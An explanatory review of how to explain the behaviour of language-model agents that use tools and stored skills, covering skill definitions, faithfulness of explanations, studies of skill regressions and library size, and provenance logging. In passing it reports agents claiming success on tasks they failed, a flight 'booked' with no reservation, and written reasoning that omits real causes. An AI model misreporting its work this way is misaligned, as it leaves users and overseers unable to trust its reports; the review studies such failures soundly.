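# Explaining the behaviour of language-model agents that use tools and learned skills

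## What these agents are made of and what an explanation must answer

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, a program trained to continue text, picks actions and receives their results as more text. A user states a task in ordinary words. The model writes a request, such as one to open a file. Other software carries out the request and returns the contents, which the model reads before writing its next request. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, write one turn of this cycle as oₜ → rₜ → aₜ → oₜ₊₁, where these stand for an observation, a state of reasoning, an action, and the new observation that results. Many agents also use stored, reusable procedures called skills, and some add new ones from their own experience.

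Most methods for explaining AI were developed for systems simpler than these agents. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, observe that research on explaining AI still deals mainly with single outputs, such as one label for one image, while an agent's risks depend on a sequence of steps in which early results affect later ones.

### The parts

The model produces only text, and it bases each action on the text available to it at that moment, called its context. The context holds the user's task, the results so far, and standing instructions from the developers, known as the system prompt. It has a maximum size, which explains much of how designers store skills.

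The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, loads skills and returns results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An explanation of an agent's behaviour must also consider both. If an agent reports a wrong total because the harness cut a long file short before the model read it, studying the model alone won't reveal the cause.

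A tool is a single action the agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a program. It has a fixed interface and makes no decisions. Zhou and colleagues note that a search tool comes with no guidance on when to search, and a code interpreter comes with none on how to check what the code returned. Memory, in the narrow sense, is the store of facts and past observations that the agent can look up. In a broader sense, it also includes skills, which are a memory of how to do things.

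A trajectory is the ordered sequence of observations, reasoning, actions and results in one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent can end a run with the message "Your flight has been booked" even though the airline's database has no reservation.

### What makes something a skill

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 papers, gives the most exact definition of a skill, as a set of four components, S = (C, π, T, R). For example, a hypothetical skill called *clean-dates* turns dates typed as text into dates a spreadsheet can sort.

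- C, the applicability condition, takes the current observation and the goal and returns yes or no. For *clean-dates*: yes, if the task needs dates in order and the column holds text.
- π, the procedure (Jiang and colleagues call it the policy), takes the observation and the history so far and returns the next action, or calls another skill. Here: inspect the first twenty rows, decide whether the day or the month comes first, run a conversion script.
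- T, the stopping condition, takes the observation, the history and the goal, and returns whether the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise. Here: stop when every cell holds a real date, or when the script has failed twice.
- R, the interface, is the name, the inputs and the form of the result: *clean-dates* takes a file and a column and returns the number of cells it converted.

A skill needs all four components. Without C, nothing specifies when to use the procedure. Without T, the caller cannot determine when to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without π, the skill has a name but no procedure. The definition also distinguishes skills from plans, which an agent makes for one task and then discards.

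Real skills fill these slots loosely. Jiang and colleagues allow C to be a score with a threshold, and they allow the harness to supply C and T from outside the skill. Zhou and colleagues use a different triple (an instruction document, supporting resources and applicability conditions) with no separate stopping condition. If a program computes C, reading the program shows why the skill started, but if C is an English sentence and the model decides whether it fits, that decision also needs an explanation.

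### How an agent comes to have skills

Later systems adapted the learning loop of Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Voyager uses OpenAI's GPT-4 without changing the model, and stores everything it learns in a library of programs outside the model.

The loop starts when GPT-4 reads the agent's inventory, surroundings and past successes and failures, and proposes a task slightly harder than before. It then writes a program to do the task. The harness runs the program in the game and returns feedback from the environment and error messages from the code interpreter. The environment might report, for example, that the agent needs two more planks before it can make sticks. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which the game lacks, the error message led it to write code for a wooden axe instead. A separate GPT-4 instance, acting as critic,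 reads the agent's state and judges whether the program achieved the task. If not, the critic suggests a remedy and GPT-4 revises the code. After four rounds without success, the agent moves on to another task.

When a program passes, the harness adds it to the library. A smaller model, GPT-3.5, writes a description of the program, and the harness converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness searches the library using that draft and the latest feedback, then adds the five closest programs to GPT-4's context so that GPT-4 can build new programs from them.

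The library helped, though the evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues ran each version only three times. With the library, the agent reached iron tools after an average of 21 rounds of prompting, compared with 29 without it. One of the three runs with the library reached diamond tools, and none did without it. The agent reached stone tools slightly sooner without the library (9 rounds against 11). The benefit was clearer on four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, where the agent averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task with its library and 26 to 36 without it. Removing the critic cut the number of distinct items the agent discovered by 73%. But the critic also made mistakes, sometimes failing to recognise that spider string in the inventory meant the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake can keep a working program out of the library, and wrongly judging a task complete would let a faulty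 one in.

A Voyager agent's action may depend on a program from a much earlier task, stored under a description that a different model wrote and kept because a critic approved it.

Many current skills are mainly text. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the Agent Skills format, which the company published as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The format's *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md and may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. SKILL.md starts with the skill's name and a short description, followed by the full instructions, called the skill body.

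The harness loads a skill's description and body at different times. At startup it puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, where they stay. In Anthropic's *Why use Skills*, the description of a skill for PDF files begins "Extract text and tables from PDF files, fill forms, merge documents" and then lists when to use it. If the user asks for help with a PDF form, the model sees this description, calls a tool to read the body, reads a second file on filling forms that the body points to, and starts work. If the user asks about something else, the body never enters the context. An agent can therefore have hundreds of skills available while using little of its context. But the descriptions also remain in the context during unrelated tasks, where their effects make it harder to find the causes of the agent's behaviour. The model can also run a script in the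 skill's folder without reading its code, so the script's output can shape the next action even though the code never enters the context.

Text skills can also come from experience. Anthropic advises users to ask Claude to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and then to watch how it uses that skill. This is Voyager's loop with a person as the critic. Jiang and colleagues note that, compared with code, text skills are easy for people to write and inspect, but their wording is open to interpretation and ordinary software tests cannot verify them.

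### One run, six questions

Suppose an agent works on spreadsheets for a wholesaler in London. It can read cells, write cells and run Python code. Its two text skills are *clean-dates* and *monthly-summary*, which totals a column of amounts by month. The user asks for last year's sales by month.

The agent reads the first twenty rows of the order sheet and finds dates stored as text, such as 02/01/2025, 03/01/2025 and 06/01/2025. It opens the body of *clean-dates*, where the rule is to read the column day-first if the first number in any of the first twenty dates is above 12, and month-first otherwise. The sheet is in date order from the start of January, so none of those dates has a first number above 12, and the agent runs the conversion script with the month-first setting. Where that setting would give an impossible date, such as 17/01/2025, the script switches to day-first without reporting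 an error. The agent then opens *monthly-summary*, writes twelve totals to a new sheet and tells the user that the job is done. The totals are wrong because some orders are counted in the wrong month, such as those of 3 January, which are counted in March.

Raza and colleagues sort users' questions into cause (why did I get this result?), process (how did the agent reach it?) and impact (what does it mean for me?). *From Features to Actions* (2026) lists more detailed questions about how an agent works, such as why it chose a tool, dropped a strategy, carried an error forward or failed to recover from one. For an agent with skills, cause and process break down into six questions.

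| Question | In the spreadsheet run |
|---|---|
| Why this tool? | Why did the agent run Python code when a spreadsheet formula would have served? |
| Why this skill? | Why did it open *clean-dates*, when it could have converted the column unaided? |
| Which information drove the action? | Did the month-first setting come from the skill's rule, from the twenty rows, or from a habit the model acquired in training? |
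| Where did the run fail? | At the conversion, at the decision to look at only twenty rows, or at the end, when the agent did not check the totals? |
| Did the skill matter? | Would the agent have read the dates month-first without *clean-dates*? |
| How did the skill come to exist? | Who or what wrote the twenty-row rule, and from what kind of files? |

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The trajectory shows that the agent opened *clean-dates*, but a model trained on many American spreadsheets might have read the dates month-first anyway, so the agent could have followed the skill and still have made the same mistake without it. The wrong dates first appear at the conversion, but the fault may lie in a rule that somebody wrote months before the run began. The twenty rows also contained a clue that the rule does not use: the first number climbs while the second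 stays at 01, as it would in a day-first list for January. Whether that clue influenced the model is a question about information, which locating the failure does not answer.

On the last question, Zhou and colleagues count four sources of skills: people write them, agents distil them from past runs, agents construct them on demand for a particular task, and programs extract them from documents or code. If an agent distilled *clean-dates* from a month of work on American files, the rule summarised its experience accurately but did not suit files from London. Only a record of the skill's origin would show this.

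### Plausible and faithful explanations

The user asks the agent why it read the dates month-first. It replies that month-first is the usual American format and that nothing in the rows it saw contradicted that. The answer is sensible, but it may not describe what happened.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's decision. Most later work uses this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg considered one that is plausible but unfaithful perhaps the worst case. Their example was a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive account of the model's reasons, and mistakes the account for the model's real reasoning.

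People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation that helps people work isn't necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and their results would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decides.

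The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is the obvious candidate for a faithful explanation of an agent's behaviour, and it can be useful if it is checked against other evidence. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such text can read like a logical derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer, and that its words need not function in the model the way a reader would understand them.

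Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a stand-in. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these stand-ins rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One of the more usable comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the spreadsheet case, the agent could be given the same rows on a sheet headed with a London address and prices in pounds. An observer who believed the agent's stated reason would expect it to switch to day-first, while one who thought it was following the twenty-row rule would expect month-first again. If the agent reads the dates month-first, its explanation has made the observer's prediction worse.

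An explanation can pass this test without meeting the definition, because two different processes can give the same answers on every input anyone tries. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful everywhere, and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That standard is more useful for agents too, because an agent's account may be reliable about why it opened a file but not about why it trusted a script.

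### One run or many

Agents vary from run to run, even on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding in all three of three runs. Why an agent opened *clean-dates* on Tuesday is therefore a separate question from why it tends to open *clean-dates*, and evidence for one answer can be poor evidence for the other.

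Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 spreadsheet tasks without a skill and 70 of 100 comparable tasks with it. The skill tends to add about 20 successes per 100 tasks, but the two rates don't determine whether a particular one of the 70 successes depended on it. At one extreme, the skill turned 20 failures into successes and caused no new failures, so 20 of the 70 successes depended on it. At the other, it turned all 50 failures into successes but caused 30 new failures, so 50 of the 70 depended on it. The chance that a particular success depended on the skill is therefore anywhere from 29% to 71%. A developer can decide whether to keep the skill despite that uncertainty, but a customer disputing one invoice needs a more definite answer.

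### The claim that tools and skills make agents easier to understand

Early on, researchers were optimistic that tools and learned skills would make agents easier to understand. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) contrasted the opacity of language models with the visible steps of tool use, and concluded that users "can easily understand why certain tools are called". Xi, Chen and colleagues made the same case more cautiously in their survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023). They wrote that agents that work through tools show "stronger interpretability and robustness", because tool execution can reflect how the agent approached the problem. *Lifelong Learning of Large Language Model based Agents* (2025) repeated the point. Wang and colleagues made a similar claim about skills, calling Voyager's programs interpretable.

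None of these works tested the claim. The two 2023 works on tools argue for it in a few sentences, and the Voyager experiments measured items found, distance travelled and tasks completed, but not whether anyone understood the agent better. Part of the claim is surely right. A log that shows a call to a conversion script, with its settings, is more informative than a final answer alone, and a person who reads *clean-dates* can spot the twenty-row rule and object to it. But the log does not show the reason for the call, and the text of a skill does not show whether the model followed it or needed it. Zhou and colleagues, writing three years after Voyager, use the more cautious phrase "partially inspectable".

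The history of attention is a reason for caution about the claim that readable skills make an agent easier to understand. Some researchers once regarded attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights different parts of its input, as inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg drew a general rule: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." The claim about skills can be tested by giving one group of people the text of *clean-dates*, withholding it from another, and asking both to predict how the agent will treat the next hundred date columns. If the claim is right, the first group should predict better.

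## Why the causes of a decision are hard to find

The log of the spreadsheet run shows the agent opening *clean-dates* and then misreading the dates, which makes the skill an obvious suspect. But a skill can influence a run before the agent opens it, or without the agent opening it at all. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, and distinguishes five points at which a skill can act:

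- Exposure is which skills the agent can see or call. The spreadsheet agent's context holds the descriptions of *clean-dates* and *monthly-summary* before the user types anything.
- Retrieval is which skills a search or ranking program puts first for the current task, as when Voyager's harness looks up the five closest programs. An agent with two skills doesn't need this step.
- Activation is whether the skill's body enters the context, or whether a tool runs.
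- Use is whether the agent follows what it has loaded. It could read the twenty-row rule and convert the dates day-first anyway.
- Outcome is whether the task succeeds, and at what cost, delay and risk.

An agent's behaviour at one of these points is a poor guide to its behaviour at the next. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 154 medical tasks, each with a skill that contained the method needed, and ran every model in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents opened the skill in 12% of runs under Claude Code and 65% under Codex, and answered correctly in 26% and 50% respectively. When the prompt told them to read the skill and apply it, results under the two harnesses were within two percentage points of each other. Hua and colleagues chose most of the tasks because an agent failed them alone but solved them when told to use the skill,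 so these rates describe hard cases.

An agent could open a skill and still not follow it. In one run, an agent had to calculate the delta gap, a measure of acid balance in the blood. It read the skill's rule, called it "unambiguous", and then submitted an answer based on a different formula it had memorised. If a log recorded only which skills the agent opened, this run would look as if the skill had guided it.

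### Why the five points do not form a chain

The five points do not form a chain, so an investigator cannot rule out a skill just because the log shows that the agent never opened it. Zhang points out two ways in which exposure can affect the outcome directly. Names and descriptions in the system prompt can change what the agent does even if it never calls the skills they describe, and a longer context can change its behaviour even when it picks the right skill. The order of the points also varies, since retrieval comes before exposure in Voyager but after it with Agent Skills.

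The sequence also repeats at every step, and each action changes what the agent sees next. Once the conversion script has run, the column holds real dates, and the agent can no longer see the original text, where the climbing first numbers might have revealed the mistake. The agent then opens *monthly-summary* and works from the dates *clean-dates* left behind, so the second skill can work perfectly and still produce wrong totals.

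*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) shows the same difficulty with tools, using an agent that turns questions into database queries. Removing a tool takes away both its action and the information it gives the agent, so the study also tested a read-only substitute that provided the information without the action. In some cases, removing the tool had seemed to make no significant difference only because two large effects cancelled out. In others, the tool had seemed indispensable, but the agent did better with the substitute.

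### Tasks that skills fix and tasks that they break

*The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about skills that affect an agent's behaviour without being called. Tank and Nama used 486 office tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). OfficeQA-Pro supplied 94 questions about US Treasury documents, and SpreadsheetBench supplied 392 requests to edit a workbook. They tested three combinations of model and harness on these tasks: MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

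Each of the three combinations first did all 486 tasks without skills. An analysis of those trajectories produced a list of recurring, fixable errors. Three skill-writing systems, one from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and Tank and Nama's own, each turned the list into a library of between 3 and 23 skills. The agents then repeated every task with each library, which brought the total to 5,832 runs across the four conditions.

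Tank and Nama call a task a gain if the agent failed it without skills and solved it with them, and a regression if the reverse happened. Across the eighteen comparisons (three libraries for each of three agents on two benchmarks), they counted 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. Every library had some regressions. With OpenAI's library, for example, the MiniMax agent gained 45 spreadsheet tasks and lost 41. Its pass rate rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%, although 86 of its 392 results changed, some no doubt by chance.

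To find out why skills made tasks fail, Tank and Nama compared the trajectories with and without skills for all 81 regressions on OfficeQA-Pro. They propose three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What went wrong | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected reading ("grounding displacement") | The agent opened a skill, and its procedure led to the wrong table, figure or definition | 59 |
| Influence by mere presence ("skill-description osmosis") | The agent opened no skill, but the descriptions in its context changed the answer | 14 |
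| Suppressed checking ("verification displacement") | The skill's procedure replaced a check that the agent would otherwise have made | 3, all combined with a misreading |
| Other | No evidence of influence, or no readable trajectory | 5 |

### Skills that act without being called

One OfficeQA-Pro question asks for the centred moving average of the customs-duty rate on dutiable goods for the fiscal years 1939 to 1941. The correct answer is 37.7%, and the grader accepts answers within about 1% of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed without skills, answering 37.708%, but failed with each of the three skill libraries, answering 38.757% each time. It opened no skills in those three runs, so the libraries had added only the skills' names and descriptions to its context.

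Tank and Nama give two reasons for blaming the descriptions. The agent made the same error, to three decimal places, under all three libraries, and all three sets of descriptions contained the word "revised", which fits an agent that went looking for a revised version of the customs figure. This evidence is suggestive, but the comparison depends on a single run without skills. An agent that gave the answer 38.757% three-quarters of the time, regardless of its context, would produce this pattern about 11% of the time, and the pattern could have appeared in any of 94 questions.

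A spreadsheet task illustrates the proposed mechanism. The instruction was to extract "the number of the last day" from a list of dates ending on 10 January 2024, and the expected answer was 10. Without skills, the MiniMax agent wrote 10. With each library it wrote 45301, Excel's internal number for that date, again without opening a skill. One of the skill descriptions concerned number formats, including an integer format, and in all three runs with a library the agent reasoned about serial numbers or number formats. The instruction allows both readings, so a small influence could have been enough to change which one the agent chose. The log would not show that the description was a cause, because the agent took no action involving it.

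Tank and Nama also argue that the mere presence of skills helps more often than it harms. With Anthropic's library, the MiniMax agent gained 62 spreadsheet tasks, 52 of them without opening a skill. However, they counted every gain in which the agent opened no skill, but counted a regression only if there was some sign that the skills' presence had influenced the agent. GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at most 1% of spreadsheet tasks, and with each library it had 28 to 30 gains and 23 to 27 regressions. Chance could easily produce gains and regressions in such similar numbers.

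### Misdirected reading and suppressed checking

In most of the classified regressions, the agent had opened a skill that was involved. For one question, the agent had to calculate the absolute difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946, in millions of dollars. Without skills, the MiniMax agent read 549 for 1934 and 407 for 1946, and correctly answered 142. With Anthropic's library, it opened two skills for navigating documents and doing arithmetic. It again read 407 for 1946, but read 949 for 1934 and answered 542.

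The subtraction was correct both times, so checking the agent's arithmetic would not reveal the fault. Tank and Nama conclude that a navigation skill sent the agent to the wrong figure. That may be right, but 549 and 949 differ by one digit, so the agent could also have found the correct cell and misread it. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing which page and cell the agent read and which skills it opened.

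Suppressed checking was rare on OfficeQA-Pro, perhaps because an answer that is a single number leaves little to check. Tank and Nama illustrate it with a question about the absolute percentage change in a Treasury fund's assets. The agent answered 4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them. The size was right, but an absolute change cannot be negative, and the agent did not correct the sign. Tank and Nama classified the error as a misreading, so even this case is not a clear example of suppressed checking.

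*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a clearer example from a coding agent. The skill ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there. Without the skill, the agent went on to run the validation that its unit tests depended on. The agent failed because it left out this step, although the skill contained no instruction to skip validation.

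### How far this evidence goes

Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. One author assigned all the labels. On SpreadsheetBench, they attribute 32 of the 243 regressions to a grading program that could not evaluate some correct formulas.

Five of the eighteen net effects were significant when tested individually, but only three remained significant after correction for multiple tests. All three were for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench. This agent opened skills on about half to four-fifths of those tasks, and Tank and Nama attributed none of its regressions there to the mere presence of skills. Their best-supported result is therefore that skills helped an agent that opened them. The evidence that skills influence an agent that doesn't call them depends on individual trajectories.

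Zhang considers those trajectories valuable but notes that the study had no condition with descriptions alone. Tank and Nama also recommend running each task with no library, with descriptions only, and with descriptions and bodies. Hua and colleagues made part of this comparison on 87 medical tasks. Accuracy was 92% when the agent could open the full skills and 51% when it could see only the descriptions. The difference measures what the bodies and reference files added. Measuring the effect of the descriptions would also require running the same tasks without them.

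*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a more direct test with coding agents. In 320 of the 20,400 trials, the researchers will vary whether a skill is present and record whether the agent takes an unrequested action. They will run each condition ten times per model and harness to help separate the influence of a skill's description from ordinary variation.

### What happens as a library grows

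A skill can also affect a decision by drawing the agent away from a better skill. Song and Wei (2026) call this skill shadowing in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, a Databricks study. In one task, the agent had to count coins in a video of a Mario game. The library included suitable skills for handling video and counting objects, but also *video-frame-extraction*, whose description looked closer to the request. They report that the agent called *video-frame-extraction* in all 26 runs.

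Song and Wei started with SkillsBench, a benchmark of 88 tasks that come with their own skills. They kept a task for a given model only if each of its skills, tested alone, raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points. This left 21 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents attempted each task with only its helpful skills installed, and then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills, for 2,545 runs in total. The pass rate was 8 points lower with 52 skills than with the helpful skills alone, 14 lower with 102 and 21 lower with 202.

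To divide the loss between wrong selection and added context, Song and Wei sorted the runs into three groups by what the agent called: only helpful skills, at least one other skill, or no skill. The pass rate is the sum over the groups of π × ρ, where π is a group's share of the runs and ρ is its pass rate. With stars for the values when only helpful skills are installed, the drop is:

Σ π\*(ρ\* − ρ) + Σ (π\* − π)ρ

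The first sum is the loss from added context: it keeps the agent's choices as they were and changes only how well each group performs. The second is the loss from selection, which changes the choices and keeps each group's performance at its level in the large library. The figures for both models together were:

| What the agent called | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
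|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful skills | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one other skill | 0% | 8.9% | – | about 9% |
| No skill | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

The context term is 0.88 × (0.52 − 0.45) + 0.12 × (0.12 − 0.07), or about 0.07. The selection term is about 0.13 when calculated from these rounded figures, and Song and Wei report 0.14. Their 95% intervals are 0.06 to 0.26 for selection and −0.13 to 0.25 for context, so the data are compatible with no loss from context or with a larger loss from context than from selection.

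Haiku mostly stopped calling skills, with the share of its runs that called none rising from 19% to 66%. Sonnet kept calling them but more often chose a wrong one, in 14% of runs with the largest library. Selection accounts for most of Haiku's loss. For Sonnet, the estimate is larger for context (0.11) than for selection (0.04), though neither is distinguishable from zero. The conclusion that selection is the main bottleneck is therefore based largely on Haiku's results.

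Comparing the groups is also a problem because the agent decides which group a run falls into. With 102 skills, Sonnet called no skill in about 6% of its runs and passed every one of them, presumably because it skipped skills on tasks it could already do. As the library grows, the mix of tasks in each group can change, and the formula would count part of that change as an effect of context. Zhang adds that Song and Wei do not say whether they used separate runs to choose the tasks and to measure the drop. If they used the same runs, lucky results with the helpful skills would have made the drop look larger.

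In a later experiment, *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of the added text's length from that of its meaning. They tested three other models on 82 SkillsBench tasks, adding up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of relevant skills that agents opened fell from 74% to 27%, and the share of runs in which they opened none rose from 9% to 52%. Yet when choosing skills was their only job, the same models picked out 74% of the relevant skills from the full library. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant names, descriptions and file locations with placeholders of about the same length. This raised the share of relevant skills opened from 19% to 64%, close to the 74% opened with no extra skills. Most of the harm on those tasks therefore came from the meaning of the irrelevant text. If the spreadsheet agent had not opened *clean-dates*,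 the reason might have been the descriptions of skills unrelated to dates.

Larger libraries do not always lower task success. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on SkillsBench tasks with between 5 and 100 skills available. The share of the skills they used that were right for the task fell from 30% to 3%, but their success rate went from 36% to 39%. Song and Wei's different result may be partly due to their choice of tasks. They kept only tasks on which every skill helped, so missing a skill was likely to hurt performance. Liu and colleagues used a broader set of tasks and also found that success could hold up. With 100 irrelevant skills, one of their models, GLM-5, opened far fewer of the relevant skills, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in three runs fell only from 57% to 56%.

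## What to record so that a run can be explained later

Developers have to choose what to record before they know which runs people will question. If the spreadsheet agent's harness logs only the skills the agent opened, nobody can check later whether the description of an unopened skill changed the result.

### What to log at each step

Every request and result passes through the harness, so it can save most of what an investigator will need.

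| What to record | Question it answers | In the spreadsheet run |
|---|---|---|
| The exact context, including anything the harness cut or summarised | What could the agent have read when it acted? | Did all twenty rows reach the model? |
| The names and descriptions of all visible skills | Could a skill have had an effect without the agent opening it? | The description of *monthly-summary* was in the context when the agent chose a date format |
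| The skill bodies and files loaded, with times | Did the agent read the instructions before it acted? | It opened *clean-dates* before it converted the dates |
| The version of each skill, script and tool | Which wording or code did the agent have? | The twenty-row rule as it stood that day |
| Skill searches, with the full ranking and scores | Why this skill and not another? | Nothing to record, since the agent has only two skills |
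| Tool arguments, results and errors | What did the agent ask for and get? | The month-first setting |
| Changes to files, databases and accounts | What did the action really do? | The contents of each date cell before and after |
| The versions of the model and harness, and the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words | Could the same context lead to a different action? | Would a second run also choose month-first? |

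A run's record should include the changes a tool makes to data as well as the result it returns. For example, a date-conversion script's arguments and result can both look normal even if it read 17/01/2025 day-first and 03/01/2025 month-first. Comparing the cells before and after the conversion would show the inconsistency.

### From a log to a graph

A log lists events in order, but an investigator also needs to know how they are connected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, represent a run as an execution-provenance graph. Some of its nodes are items with content, such as a document, a tool result, a setting or a claim. Others are events with an actor and a duration, such as a reasoning step or a tool call. A single log entry for a tool call therefore becomes at least two nodes, one for the call and one for its output. The graph has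 nine kinds of link:

| Link | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step received an item | From the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | From the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | From the log, if the store keeps versions |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | From the log if the harness started the step automatically, otherwise by rerunning |
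| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without something | By rerunning without it, or by tracking the flow of information |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | By comparing them, or from the agent's own report |
| Support | An item's content justifies a claim or a step | By human or model judgement |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be right | By judgement |
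| Invalidate | A later item makes an earlier one unusable | By judgement, including which source has more authority |

The difference between "use" and "depend-on" matters most for skills. The harness can log that the text of *clean-dates* entered the context, but no log can establish that the agent would have acted differently without it. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to log each step, and to spend any remaining budget on the ability to rerun steps and on careful human labelling rather than on logging every token (a word or part of a word). They also treat the agent's written reasoning and citations as declarations that need checking.

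Here is a small graph of the spreadsheet run, reduced to four steps and leaving out the amounts:

| Step | Uses | Generates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the sheet | Original date column | First twenty rows |
| 2. Choose a setting | First twenty rows, text of *clean-dates* | The setting "month-first" |
| 3. Convert the dates | Original date column, the setting | Converted column |
| 4. Add up the sales | Converted column | Monthly totals |

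The harness can log all ten of these links, and an annotator could add four more. The converted column derives from the original, and the totals derive from the converted column. The converted column also supports the totals, since anyone who accepted its dates would get the same totals. The original column contradicts the setting, because it contains 17/01/2025.

Wang and colleagues also define a reduced graph, the evidence view, to show what an answer is based on. It keeps the support, contradict, invalidate and derive links and drops the other five kinds. It then adds a "candidate" link wherever content could have passed through the dropped steps to a claim or final answer but nobody has judged whether the content supports it. For the spreadsheet run, the evidence view keeps the annotator's four links, drops the ten from the log, and adds four candidate links connecting the totals to the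 original column, the twenty rows, the skill text and the setting.

A reader can use the evidence view to trace the wrong totals back to the contradicted setting, but the view omits the steps and any finding about what they depended on. An agent that followed the twenty-row rule and an agent that read dates month-first out of habit would have the same evidence view, so it cannot show whether the skill mattered.

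Even for the full graph, there is no agreed way to test accuracy. Annotators can reasonably disagree about some links, and none of the 25 benchmark entries that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests a complete graph.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Few users will want to read a graph. *From Features to Actions* proposes a shorter format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and signs of its reliability. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace that connects the agent's reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the user's request, the arguments and results of each tool call, and changes to the agent's plan or memory. The signs of reliability are whether the trace meets the requirements in a rubric, such as choosing the right tool, and whether a rerun gives consistent results.

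A packet for the disputed spreadsheet could contain:

- Explanation: the agent read the dates month-first because it followed the twenty-row rule in *clean-dates*.
- Evidence: the twenty rows, the version of *clean-dates* that the agent read, the script's arguments and the changed cells.
- Reliability: the agent chose month-first in ten out of ten reruns with the skill, and in nine out of ten without it.

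With these invented figures, the reruns undermine the explanation even though all the evidence is correct. A packet without the reruns would look just as convincing. For its agent experiments, *From Features to Actions* reports reliability checks that were rubric scores from a language model. Those experiments did not test whether people who receive a packet reach better conclusions.

### Where a learned skill came from

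If *clean-dates* did cause the error, we next need to know who or what wrote the twenty-row rule. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, compares systems by what they edit, what check an edit must pass, and what record remains of the skill's origins. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually full record of this kind, kept by a commercial service from their company, Zep.

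The harness records each attempt at a task as a sequence of events with a reported outcome. Zep stores the verification of that outcome separately, because an agent can report success on a task it failed. A language model called the Reflector then proposes a new skill or an edit, citing the events behind each claim. Ordinary code checks that the cited events exist, and another model call, the Curator, judges whether they support the claims. Only successes verified by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system can support a new skill. Failed attempts can support a warning in the skill but not a step in its procedure.

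Each admitted edit creates a permanent new version. Zep also records which attempts the Reflector had available, which it left out, and what happened to rejected proposals. A human reviewer can see the citations, but the agent normally receives a copy without them.

With such a record, an investigator could work backwards from the twenty-row rule. Suppose the rule cites nine runs, all on American files, and a person confirmed the totals each time. The original version checked the whole column, but an edit in March cut this to twenty rows after a slow run on a large file. The edit passed the admission check because the new version gave the right totals on the same American files. The investigator would then know which edit introduced the fault and why the check missed it.

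Merging edits makes it harder to trace a skill's text to its origins. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a system that proposes edits from many runs in parallel and combines them into one skill, so a single sentence may come from several runs. Records can also be wrong if a model writes them. The system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) uses a model to extract facts about each run, then corrects them against the software's own record of skill calls, deleting calls the model invented and restoring those it missed. It also stores the task that led to each skill and to each later edit. But the paper cautions that this history does not establish causes, since a run may use several skills and its result may also depend on other things.

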